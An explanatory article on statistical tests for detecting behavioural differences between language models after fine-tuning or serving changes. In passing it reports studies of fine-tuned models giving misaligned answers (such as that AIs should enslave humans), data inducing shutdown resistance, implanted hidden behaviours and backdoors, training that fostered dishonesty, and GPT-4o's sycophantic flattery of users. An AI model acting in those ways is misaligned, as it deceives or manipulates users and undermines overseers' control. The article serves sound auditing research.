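# Statistical Power and Interpretability in Detecting Behavioral Differences Between Language Models

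## Comparing two models by their responses

Behavioral comparison of language models uses the text that two models write to determine whether and how their behavior differs. The models are usually closely related, such as the same model before and after extra training, or last month's and this month's versions of a commercial chatbot. Developers compare models before a release. Outside auditors also compare them, often with no access beyond sending prompts and reading the responses. Statistical tests assess whether two sets of responses come from the same source. Descriptive methods produce a statement of the difference, such as "the new model praises the user more often", which the developer or auditor then has to check. A test result and a description are not always available together, and much of the subject concerns what an auditor gives up by insisting on a description.

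A language model builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. So for each prompt $x$, a model defines a probability distribution $P(y \mid x)$ over all possible responses $y$, and a second model defines another, $Q(y \mid x)$. Neither distribution can be written out in full because there are too many possible responses. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama-3 models, which have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The number of possible 250-token responses has more than 1,200 digits. An auditor therefore has to compare models using samples of their responses.

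The samples depend on what the auditor asks. The prompt set is the collection of prompts on which the auditor compares the models, and $\pi(x)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$ from it. In the setup of Gao and colleagues, two models count as the same if

$$\pi(x)\,P(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,Q(y \mid x)$$

for every prompt and every response. If a prompt never comes up, $\pi(x)$ is zero and the equation holds there no matter what the models would have answered. Two models that differ only on medical questions are identical on a prompt set about cooking.

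### Why fine-tuned models need auditing

Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main training, usually on much less data and for a particular purpose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two common forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a set of ideal responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both forms adjust the same internal numbers that produce all the model's other responses, so the effects can extend beyond the task the developer had in mind.

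The best-known demonstration comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes, with no comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code outright, for instance to teach a class, so the code alone does not explain it.

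Training data can change a model's behavior even when it has no readable content. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, then discarded any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

These are laboratory cases, but developers have seen the same problem in products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the previous version's training included business skills and resistance to adversarial agents. Anthropic dropped this training after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty.

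People often seem unable to predict a model's unexpected behaviors from its training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for fine-tuning datasets that read like ordinary training material but cause some unrelated behavior, such as resisting shutdown. The search produced 6,575 datasets. On a sample of 64, machine learning researchers correctly picked out a behavior the data would cause in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model was correct in 86%. These results suggest that reading the data is a weak substitute for looking at what the trained model does. Because the search favored surprising datasets, the 63% doesn't estimate how often everyday fine-tuning surprises people.

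Researchers usually compare two models by running a fixed set of evaluations. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluation can detect only what its designers built it to measure. Many tests also reduce a response to a single token, such as "Yes" or "No". *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) notes that two models can agree on that token and then hedge or justify it quite differently. Benchmarks also tend to take the most probable token at every step, but Gao and colleagues observe that users mostly get random samples, so a benchmark can miss a change that affects only the less likely answers.

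In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after launch.

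The fine-tuned models in *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with implanted hidden behaviors, kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on four instruction-following benchmarks. However, a direct comparison of responses showed that they invented facts they could not know and wandered off topic.

### Testing for a difference

Comparing responses directly is also difficult because samples vary. Suppose an auditor draws 100 random prompts for each of two models, collects one response per prompt, and counts the responses that open by praising the user. The fine-tuned model does it 12 times and the original 4 times. The difference could reflect a real change or just luck, since even two batches from the same model would rarely give equal counts.

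Hypothesis testing is the standard way to handle this. The auditor tries to reject a null hypothesis, here that the two models' responses follow the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. It is often misread as the probability that the models are the same. The auditor chooses a significance level, usually 5%, before looking at the data, then rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below that level.

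The procedure can produce a false alarm (Type I error), rejecting the null hypothesis when the models are the same, or a miss (Type II error), failing to reject it when they differ. *Advanced Tutorial* (Li, Berisha and Dasarathy, 2025) calls a p-value valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below the significance level with probability no greater than that level. A valid p-value therefore limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses. The probability of avoiding a miss is the test's power, the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a given difference exists.

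A permutation test is a way to get a p-value with almost no assumptions. If the two models respond identically, the label on each response recording which model wrote it is arbitrary, and swapping labels around should make no difference. So the auditor does the following:

1. Pool the 200 responses, 16 of which open with praise.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that a random 100 responses carry the name of the fine-tuned model and the rest carry the name of the original.
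3. Recompute the gap between the two counts, and repeat many times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, which was 8.

With counts this simple, a formula can replace the shuffling. The number $K$ of praising responses that land under the fine-tuned model's name follows

$$\Pr(K = k) = \binom{16}{k}\binom{184}{100-k} \Big/ \binom{200}{100}.$$

A gap of 8 or more means that $K$ is at least 12 or at most 4, and the probabilities of those outcomes add up to about 0.065. The auditor therefore cannot reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, even though one count is three times the other.

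Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that the models behave alike. If the true rates were exactly 12% and 4%, this test would have a power of about 46% with 100 responses per model, so it would miss the difference more often than not. With 300 responses per model, the power would rise above 90%. A non-significant result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what size of difference the test could have detected.

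The same procedure works for any measure of difference between two sets of responses, including measures with no convenient formula, which is why it is widely used in this field. If both models answer the same prompts, the auditor should shuffle labels only among responses to the same prompt, because those responses resemble each other regardless of which model wrote them.

### Why checking needs fresh data

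The 6.5% above counts gaps in both directions. If the auditor had committed beforehand to the claim that the fine-tuned model praises *more*, only the shuffles with $K$ of at least 12 would count. The p-value would then be about 0.033, and the test would reject. But an auditor who picks the direction after seeing 12 against 4 would have picked the opposite direction if the counts had been reversed. That gives two chances at a false alarm, so the nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes close to 10%.

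Choosing a whole hypothesis after seeing the data is the same mistake on a larger scale. If someone reads 100 responses from each of two identical models, looking for differences, one batch will by chance contain more metaphors or more mentions of dogs, and the reader will notice that. Testing for that difference on the same responses then "confirms" a coincidence. Classifiers can mislead an auditor in much the same way, since a flexible one can memorize which response came from which model and score very well on those responses.

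The remedy is sample splitting. The auditor uses one part of the data to train the classifier or write the hypothesis, and holds out the rest for the test alone. Coincidences in the first part are unlikely to recur in the second. Pope and colleagues split by prompt rather than by response, so that all responses to a prompt stay in the same part. Otherwise, the held-out data would contain near-copies of the responses used to form the hypothesis. Kempf and colleagues also split by prompt, writing hypotheses from responses to 1,000 prompts and evaluating them on responses to 500 others.

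Even with fresh data, an auditor who tests 20 false hypotheses at the 5% level has a 64% chance of accepting at least one if the tests are independent. Long lists of hypotheses therefore also need a correction for multiple testing.

Splitting the responses also reduces power. If the auditor in the example sets aside half of them for writing hypotheses, 50 per model remain for the test, and its power to detect a difference between true rates of 12% and 4% falls from 46% to about 17%. Sampling more responses can restore the power and is usually cheap, but it is harder when an outside auditor pays for every query or has few relevant prompts.

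Testing after every new batch and stopping at the first small p-value is another way of reusing data, and it gives an auditor many chances of a false alarm. Li and colleagues show that ordinary p-values are not valid under this kind of monitoring. Sequential tests keep the false-alarm rate under control however often the auditor looks. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents one for scores of a chosen behavior, such as toxicity. With hundreds of prompts, the test detected models whose safety training had been undone. When a model was compared with itself, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

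### Detecting a change and describing it

Some tests compare whole responses, for example by training a classifier to tell the two models apart, or by measuring the distance between the samples with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two responses are. Such tests can be very sensitive. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3 model on computer code and then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the training data (42 steps), their kernel test detected the change more than half the time, even though the text was unrelated to code. The result does not show what had changed in the continuations.

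For some purposes, it is enough to know that two models differ. Richter and colleagues imagine a regulator who has certified a model and can reach the deployed version only by sending it prompts. If a test shows that the deployed model no longer matches the certified one, the regulator can demand an explanation or repeat the certification, even without knowing what changed. A developer needs to know more. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the model, so a test that detects a difference after every update doesn't help the developer decide whether to release one. Something similar happened before the sycophancy episode, when some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the new model's behavior felt slightly off but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against good evaluation results and released the update.

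A difference that someone can put into words is easier to act on. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, after users complained about the manner of GPT-5.1, a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" asked for the word to be included in a check on verbal tics. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch. Because staff had a specific word to count, they could later look at where it occurred. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". This led staff to a reward signal that favored creature metaphors, and they removed that signal from training.

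In that case, a person had to notice the goblins first. Automated methods use a language model for this step. It reads responses from both models and proposes natural-language hypotheses, each claiming that one model shows some property more often, which the auditor then tests on held-out data. Each hypothesis covers one property, so its test can miss a change in a different property, or one that consists of many small shifts in wording that nobody would think to name. A classifier or a kernel might catch both. But a hypothesis that names exactly what changed lets the auditor ignore the rest of the responses, which is mostly noise, so a readable test need not have less power.

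## What counts as a behavioral difference

Almost any change to a language model alters its responses slightly, so an auditor has to decide which differences matter before testing for one. That decision goes into the null hypothesis. As before, $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' response distributions on the prompt set, here for the original model and the changed one. A behavior score $B(x,y)$ rates a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ between 0 and 1, for instance by how toxic it is, and $P_B$ and $Q_B$ are the distributions of the two models' scores. Researchers use four null hypotheses:

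- Strict equality: both models give every response to every prompt with the same probability, so $P = Q$.
- Equal scores: the two models' scores follow the same distribution, so $P_B = Q_B$.
- Tolerance: the score distributions are no further apart than a stated amount, so $D(P_B, Q_B) \le \varepsilon$ for some distance $D$.
- Composite null: the changed model responds exactly as the original would under some harmless variation, so $Q = P_c$ for some $c$ in a list $C$. The list might contain different sampling settings or different wordings of a prompt.

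Two models that satisfy strict equality also satisfy the other three, if $C$ includes the unmodified original. The looser null hypotheses are therefore harder to reject, but the auditor learns more from rejecting one. The table applies all four to some hard cases, with toxicity as the score and ways of serving the model as the list $C$, assuming unlimited samples.

| Change | Strict equality | Equal toxicity scores | Tolerance on toxicity | Composite null |
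|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, lower numerical precision | Different | Different, often by very little | Usually the same | Same if $C$ includes that precision |
| Same model, other inference software | Different | Different, sometimes by a lot | Depends on $\varepsilon$ | Same if $C$ includes that software and its settings |
| Fine-tune that only shortens answers | Different | Different only if length affects the score | Usually the same | Different, unless $C$ includes a request for brevity |
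| Fine-tune that gives harmful advice in 3% of answers | Different | Possibly the same, since bad advice can be polite | Probably the same | Different |

### The same weights can write different text

An inference engine is the software that generates text from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular engines with a reference implementation, using the same weights, prompts and hardware. They set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so that the software always picked the most probable token. One 7-billion-parameter model still scored anywhere from 61.9% to 78.5% on a test of school mathematics.

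Much of that gap came from hidden settings. The engine with the lowest score, Ollama, added an extra token to the start of the prompt and penalized the model for repeating words. Switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.4. An auditor can find and correct such settings, but rounding is harder to deal with. Engines add numbers in different orders, which changes the last digits of the result and occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Everything the model writes after that token can then differ. Turning off one engine's cache moved the same model's score on a science test by 3.5 points, or 7 of 198 questions. Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimization that consistently helped or hurt.

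These effects can change behavior that auditors care about. For example, the same model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine. The number of requests that a server processes together can also matter. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* rechecked 55 cases in which this setting seemed to have flipped a safety label. The label flipped again in 22 cases with the standard software and in none with software designed to be unaffected by batching. So an auditor who runs the original model on one engine and the fine-tuned model on another could easily blame fine-tuning for a difference that the engines caused.

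### Betting on a behavior score

The sequential test by Richter and colleagues covers both equal scores and tolerance. It needs a way to measure how far apart two score distributions are, and for this it uses a small neural network $\phi$ that turns a score into a number between $-q$ and $q$, with $q$ below ½. The neural-net distance is the largest gap in average output that any allowed network can produce:

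$$D(P_B, Q_B) = \sup_{\phi}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(b)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(b')]\big),$$

where $b$ is a score from the original model and $b'$ one from the changed model. If the score distributions are equal, the distance is zero.

The auditor then plays a betting game against the null hypothesis, starting with a wealth of $W = 1$:

1. Send a new prompt to both models and score the responses, giving $b$ and $b'$.
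2. Compute the betting score $S = \big(1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')\big)/e^{\varepsilon}$, using a network trained only on earlier prompts.
3. Multiply the wealth by $S$.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the significance level. At the 5% level this is 20. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue.

If the null hypothesis is true, the auditor can't expect to make money. The network is fixed before the new prompt arrives, so the average of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and the average betting score is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which never exceeds 1. The wealth also stays positive, because both outputs of $\phi$ have absolute value less than ½.

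This is enough to limit false alarms. Suppose the auditor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and let $p$ be the probability that it ever does. The expected wealth at stopping is at most 1. Runs that reach 20 contribute at least $20p$ to it, and the others contribute at least 0. So $20p \le 1$, and $p$ is at most 5%. This is Ville's inequality. It applies to the whole run, so the auditor can look after every prompt and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

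When there is a real difference and the network has learned where it lies, the wealth grows exponentially. If the natural logarithm of the wealth rises by 0.01 per prompt on average, the wealth takes about 300 prompts to reach 20. Larger differences make it grow faster, so the test ends sooner.

Richter and colleagues tried this on Llama3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-1.1-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on 50,000 instructions with unsafe answers, which gave them 10 altered checkpoints per model. They scored the responses for toxicity with an automatic classifier and set the tolerance to zero. With up to 2,000 prompts per run and 48 runs per checkpoint, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original. For more distant checkpoints, it often needed only a few hundred prompts.

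To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself using different random seeds, which gave the rates below 5% mentioned earlier. One of the altered Llama checkpoints, compared with itself, gave 8%, but that was 2 of 24 runs and is consistent with a true rate of 5%. For comparison, they reran an ordinary two-sample test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) after every batch. Its false-alarm rate was 8.3% on two of the three models, while the betting test's was at most 4.2%. With 24 runs, that is two false alarms versus one, so the proof is much better evidence than the experiment.

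The test requires a scorer for the behavior being tested. Toxicity is easy to score automatically, but Richter and colleagues note that nobody has a settled way to score deception from a prompt and a response. Their test can also miss a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a rare trigger, because ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

### Choosing how much change to tolerate

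The neural-net distance has no natural unit, so Richter and colleagues set their tolerances using reference comparisons. Their strictest tolerance for toxicity, 0.0038, was the distance between Llama3 and the same model with different sampling settings. Their loosest, 0.076, was the distance between Llama3 and a version trained to refuse less. They then tested five models they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and translation. At the strictest tolerance, the test flagged all five in every run. As the tolerance rose toward a model's own distance from the original, the test flagged that model less often.

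A reference comparison can give a surprisingly large tolerance. For translation, the researchers accepted any change no larger than the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this tolerance was 0.0072, and the test nearly always detected a difference from a multilingual model of the same size after 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the tolerance was 0.0604, and the test found no difference from a larger multilingual model in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts. Yet the average translation quality score was 0.123 for the multilingual model and 0.079 for Llama, a difference that a developer who cared about translation might well want to know about.

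A test that tolerates small distances can miss rare behaviors. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives harmful advice in 3% of its answers and the original never does. Even with a perfect yes-or-no score for harm, the neural-net distance between them is less than 0.03, so a test with a tolerance of 0.076 would not detect the change. The estimated distance also depends on how much data the network gets. For two of the altered Llama checkpoints, it was still rising when the researchers ran out of prompts.

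Tolerances are easier to interpret when the score has a plain meaning. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses the change in accuracy, $\theta$, defined as the share of prompts that only the new version answers correctly minus the share that only the old version does. The developer picks a tolerance $\delta$, such as one percentage point. The update is an improvement if $\theta > \delta$, a deterioration if $\theta < -\delta$, and negligible otherwise.

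This method can also establish that a change is small, which the test by Richter and colleagues can't do. Failing to reject their tolerance hypothesis might just mean that the auditor stopped too early. Zhou and colleagues call an update negligible only after rejecting both $\theta \ge \delta$ and $\theta \le -\delta$. They run four betting tests side by side, and each rejects when its wealth reaches $2/\alpha$. The threshold is twice the usual one because, whatever the true $\theta$, two of the null hypotheses are true and rejecting either could produce a wrong verdict. The main expense is human labels for the answers. A judge model reduces how many are needed by predicting the labels in advance, and the guarantee holds even if its predictions are poor.

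### Allowing for harmless variation

A behavioral difference can be large and still not matter. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama-3 model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked the same about "R.A. Fisher". The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time without the periods and 94.8% with them. The researchers collected 168,700 answers to each version, but roughly 200 to 250 per version would be enough to detect this gap 80% of the time. A small tolerance wouldn't exclude the difference, since almost 8 points is more than many changes that an auditor would want to catch. Acharyya and colleagues call such a result statistically significant but not operationally significant.

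Their solution is a composite null. The user lists wordings that ought to be equivalent, 72 in the Fisher example, and the test estimates the rate of "yes" answers for a random selection of $m$ of them. With $\hat p_j$ as the estimated rate for wording $j$ and $\hat p'$ as the rate for the new prompt, the test statistic is

$$T = \min_{j \le m} |\hat p_j - \hat p'|.$$

The test rejects only if $T$ exceeds a threshold, meaning the new prompt's rate is far from that of every sampled wording. In the experiment, this greatly reduced rejections due to the periods in "R.A.", but the test could still detect the effect of replacing "statistician" with "eugenicist". Detecting the effect of a milder replacement, "geneticist", required more data.

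The method needed at least 2 million answers to a single yes-or-no question before the researchers' bound guaranteed a false-alarm rate of 10%. The bound also assumes that the rates of the equivalent wordings are spread evenly over an interval, and in the Fisher example they were not. This experiment compared prompts, but an auditor comparing two models has the same problem, because a difference seen with one wording might vanish or reverse with another. Helm and Priebe (2026) make a similar point in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* about surveys of simulated people, where conclusions can depend on arbitrary phrasing.

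A composite null can be much cheaper if the test statistic ignores the harmless variation to begin with. Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for catching companies that sell access to one model but answer some requests with a cheaper one. Honest companies also differ from one another, since they choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts (standing instructions to the model), usually without documenting them. The list $C$ contains 16 to 19 such configurations. An auditor who has the weights of the advertised model proceeds as follows:

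1. Measure how surprising each response is under the advertised model, compared with what that model would typically write, in standard deviations.
2. Find the temperature at which these scores center on zero. This removes shifts that affect all the responses together, as most serving choices do.
3. Count the responses that are still more than 3 standard deviations too surprising.
4. Compare the count with a threshold from simulated honest audits. Each configuration in $C$ has a count that 95% of its honest audits do not exceed, and the threshold is the highest of these.

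The last step keeps false alarms at or below about 5% for every configuration on the list. Among 26 honest commercial services whose settings the researchers did not know, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the responses, 200 requests gave a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. The kernel test by Gao and colleagues, adapted to the same list of configurations, had zero power in the comparisons where the researchers tried it. Without step 2, the new test's power against each model's main substitute also fell to zero in three of four cases (two models, each with short and long answers), because the threshold then had to cover every temperature at once.

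The test's results depend heavily on what the list includes. When Mei and colleagues left out the repetition and presence penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits. Services that ran the models at 4-bit precision, much lower than usual, mostly passed on short answers. On long answers, the test flagged one such service, which had no other known peculiarity, in 13.5% of audits. The test also rarely detected substitution with the previous release of the same model, served by its developer, and its power on long answers never exceeded 7%.

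Another approach is to compare meanings, so that rewording counts for less. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) measures how similar the original responses are to each other and to the new responses, and gets a p-value from a permutation test. The null hypothesis is still strict equality, but the test can detect only differences that affect the similarity scores. When the paper tested GPT-4 on a healthcare question, telling the model to act as a doctor or nurse made no significant difference, but telling it to act as a comedian did.

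Rauba and colleagues also compared other models with GPT-4 and found significant differences for only two of eight. They take this as a sign that most of the models align with GPT-4. However, the paper's conference poster gives a p-value of 0.10 for GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that often can't answer a question coherently. A test that doesn't distinguish GPT-2 from GPT-4 has too little power for a non-significant result to be good evidence of alignment.

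### The case for a strict null, and against it

The main argument for strict equality is that the auditor doesn't have to know what to look for. The other null hypotheses require someone to decide in advance which behavior to score or which variations are harmless. OpenAI had no score for sycophancy in its release process when it shipped the sycophantic GPT-4o, so a test of its existing scores could have passed the model however strict the tolerance. A list of harmless variations can also be wrong. Pape and colleagues' result on adversarial prompts suggests that changing the inference engine can make a model noticeably less safe, even though inference software seems an obvious thing to include on such a list.

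The argument against it is that a strict null is almost always false. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the auditor knows before sampling that the two distributions differ. Whether the test rejects the null depends on the size of the difference and the number of samples. In the earlier example of responses that open by praising the user, if the true rates were 12% and 12.5%, about 67,000 responses per model would give 80% power. The p-value could then be as small as one from comparing rates of 12% and 4% in a few hundred responses, although hardly anyone would care about the smaller difference. Auditors should therefore report the estimated size of the difference and its uncertainty alongside any p-value.

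Much of this conflict goes away when the auditor controls both models. Running them on the same engine, with the same settings and prompts, removes most of the harmless variation, so the auditor has less need to allow for it in the null hypothesis. A strict test is then a reasonable first alarm for a fine-tuned model, as long as someone then finds out what changed. An outside auditor who can't see how a company serves its model needs a composite null, or at least a control comparison between two services known to run the same weights. Tolerances make most sense for behaviors that a developer has already decided to limit, and the developer should set them in understandable units, such as harmful answers per thousand.

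## Training a classifier to tell two models apart

One way to test whether two models respond differently is to train a classifier, a program that reads a response and guesses which model wrote it. If the models respond identically, a classifier can beat chance on new responses only by luck. In the classifier two-sample test, the auditor checks whether a classifier does better than luck would explain. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set the test out in five steps:

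1. Collect equally many responses from both models and label each one 0 or 1 according to its source.
2. Shuffle the responses and divide them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set. It gives each response $y$ a score $f(y)$ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the model labeled 1 wrote it.
4. Compute the accuracy, the share of the $n$ held-out responses whose score falls on the correct side of ½.
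5. Compute a p-value from the distribution that the accuracy has under the null hypothesis.

The last step is easy because, if the models are the same, each guess about a held-out response is like a fair coin flip. The number of correct guesses $K$ then follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(K = k) = \binom{n}{k} \Big/ 2^{n}.$$

With 100 held-out responses, 59 correct guesses give a p-value of 0.044 and 58 give 0.067, so the auditor needs at least 59 to reject at the 5% level.

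For larger samples, a normal approximation gives the power. Let $\tfrac12 + e$ be the true accuracy of the trained classifier, and let $z$ be the normal quantile for the significance level, which is 1.645 at 5%. The test rejects when the held-out accuracy exceeds $\tfrac12 + z/(2\sqrt n)$. The accuracy varies around $\tfrac12 + e$ with variance $(\tfrac14 - e^2)/n$, so the power is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{e\sqrt{n} - z/2}{\sqrt{\tfrac14 - e^2}}\right),$$

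where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To reach 80% power, the auditor needs about 153 held-out responses if the classifier is 60% accurate, 616 if it is 55% accurate, and 15,500 if it is 51% accurate.

Accuracies this close to chance are common when a behavior is rare. Let $A$ be the set of responses that the classifier attributes to the fine-tuned model. With equal numbers of responses from both models, the accuracy is

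$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(Q(A) - P(A)\big),$$

where $Q(A)$ is how often the fine-tuned model's responses fall in $A$ and $P(A)$ is how often the original's do. If the fine-tuned model opens with praise 12% of the time and the original 4%, a classifier that looks only for praise is 54% accurate. If the only change is harmful advice in 3% of answers, even a perfect classifier can't exceed 51.5%, and the formula asks for about 6,900 held-out responses.

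### What the test costs in power

An auditor with a fixed number of responses has to choose how many to train on. More training data usually makes the classifier more accurate but leaves fewer responses for the test. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 responses. Training on 800 might give a classifier with 57% accuracy, and a test on the other 200 would then have 63% power. Training on 500 might give only 56% accuracy, but a test on the other 500 would have 85% power.

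Counting right and wrong guesses also wastes information. In the harmful-advice example, 97% of the fine-tuned model's responses contain nothing to identify it, so the classifier can do little more than guess on them. Accuracy gives these guesses the same weight as correct answers about harmful responses, which can be almost certain. But if five held-out responses contain harmful advice and all five come from the fine-tuned model, those five alone are evidence of a difference, because the probability of this under the null hypothesis is only 1 in 32.

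Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, worked out the total loss in a case simple enough for exact mathematics. The data are lists of $d$ numbers from two normal distributions with the same known covariance and possibly different means. The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates the two groups with a flat boundary. If $\Psi$ is the distance between the means relative to the spread of the data, and there are $n$ samples from each distribution, the best possible test has a power of about

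$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{n\Psi^2}{\sqrt{8d}} - z\right)$$

when the signal is weak. For the classifier test, they obtained

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{n\Psi^2}{\sqrt{16\pi d}} - z\right).$$

The two expressions depend on $n$, $\Psi$ and $d$ in the same way. The classifier test therefore has the optimal rate: the number of samples it needs grows no faster than the best test's as the difference shrinks or the dimension rises. It is worse only by a constant factor of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4, which would mean it needs about 2.5 times as many samples.

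That constant was too pessimistic because Ramdas and his coauthors used a variance for the held-out error twice as large as their own definition implies. The journal version, *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021), gives $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, so the classifier test needs about 1.77 times as many samples as the best test. In their formula, using half the data for training contributes a factor of about 0.71, and counting right and wrong guesses contributes about 0.80. An even split between training and testing is best in this setting.

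Language-model responses are not normally distributed, and Kim and colleagues leave the constant for nonlinear classifiers as an open problem. But they prove that, for any classifier whose accuracy stays a fixed margin above chance, power approaches 100% as the sample grows. They recommend a purpose-built test when the analyst can specify the likely difference, and a flexible classifier when the data are complex and the analyst can't.

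Several methods recover some of the loss. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, use the classifier's scores instead of reducing them to right and wrong. If $f(y)$ is the true probability that one model wrote $y$, and the sample sizes are equal, then $f(y)/(1-f(y))$ is how many times more likely that model is than the other to write $y$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than one based on this ratio. Cai and colleagues average its logarithm over one model's responses and get a p-value from a permutation test. In simulations with 100-dimensional normal data, their tests had more power than accuracy tests that used the same kinds of classifier. Real scores only estimate the true probability, so optimal power is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples.

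A simpler alternative is to rank the held-out responses by score. The AUC is the probability that a random response from one model gets a higher score than a random response from the other. It equals 0.5 if the models are the same, and the Mann–Whitney test checks whether it differs from 0.5.

The auditor can also train on other data and keep all the new data for the test. In *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning*, Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues (2020) train a neural network on separate but related data, then compare the average features of the two new samples. This is a kernel test with a learned kernel. On audio, images and brain scans, it reduced the rate of missed differences by up to 35 percentage points compared with other tests. An auditor of language models could train on responses from earlier comparisons, but that would help only if the new difference resembled the old ones.

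Permutation tests can replace the binomial distribution too. The auditor can shuffle only the labels of the held-out responses, which requires training one classifier, or shuffle all the labels and retrain the classifier after each shuffle. Kim and colleagues show that both methods are valid for any classifier. Retraining may give more power, but it takes a lot of compute when the classifier is a large neural network. Shuffling only the held-out labels can help detect rare behaviors if half the held-out responses come from each model. A classifier that attributes almost every response to the original model then scores very close to 50% in every shuffle, so a real accuracy only slightly above 50% can be statistically significant.

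### How well classifiers separate language models

Classifiers can tell most language models apart almost perfectly. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a neural classifier on 10,000 responses per model and held out the rest. It named the correct model for 97.1% of the held-out responses, where guessing would give 20%. They then altered the responses in various ways and trained new classifiers on the altered text:

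| What the classifier sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Responses summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

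The classifier can get most of its accuracy from word choice alone, since shuffling the words lowers accuracy only slightly. The paraphrasing result suggests that the models also differ in content, although a paraphrase can preserve some of the original's structure.

A classifier trained on ordinary responses may be much less accurate on paraphrased ones. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier to recognize which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. It was 98.7% accurate on original passages, but only 53.1% on paraphrases and 29.0% on passages rewritten in the style of company filings. A classifier trained on examples of such rewrites was more than 99% accurate on them. The rewrites therefore still contained enough evidence to identify their source, but the first classifier had learned different cues. An auditor who reuses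 an old classifier may miss differences that a newly trained one would find.

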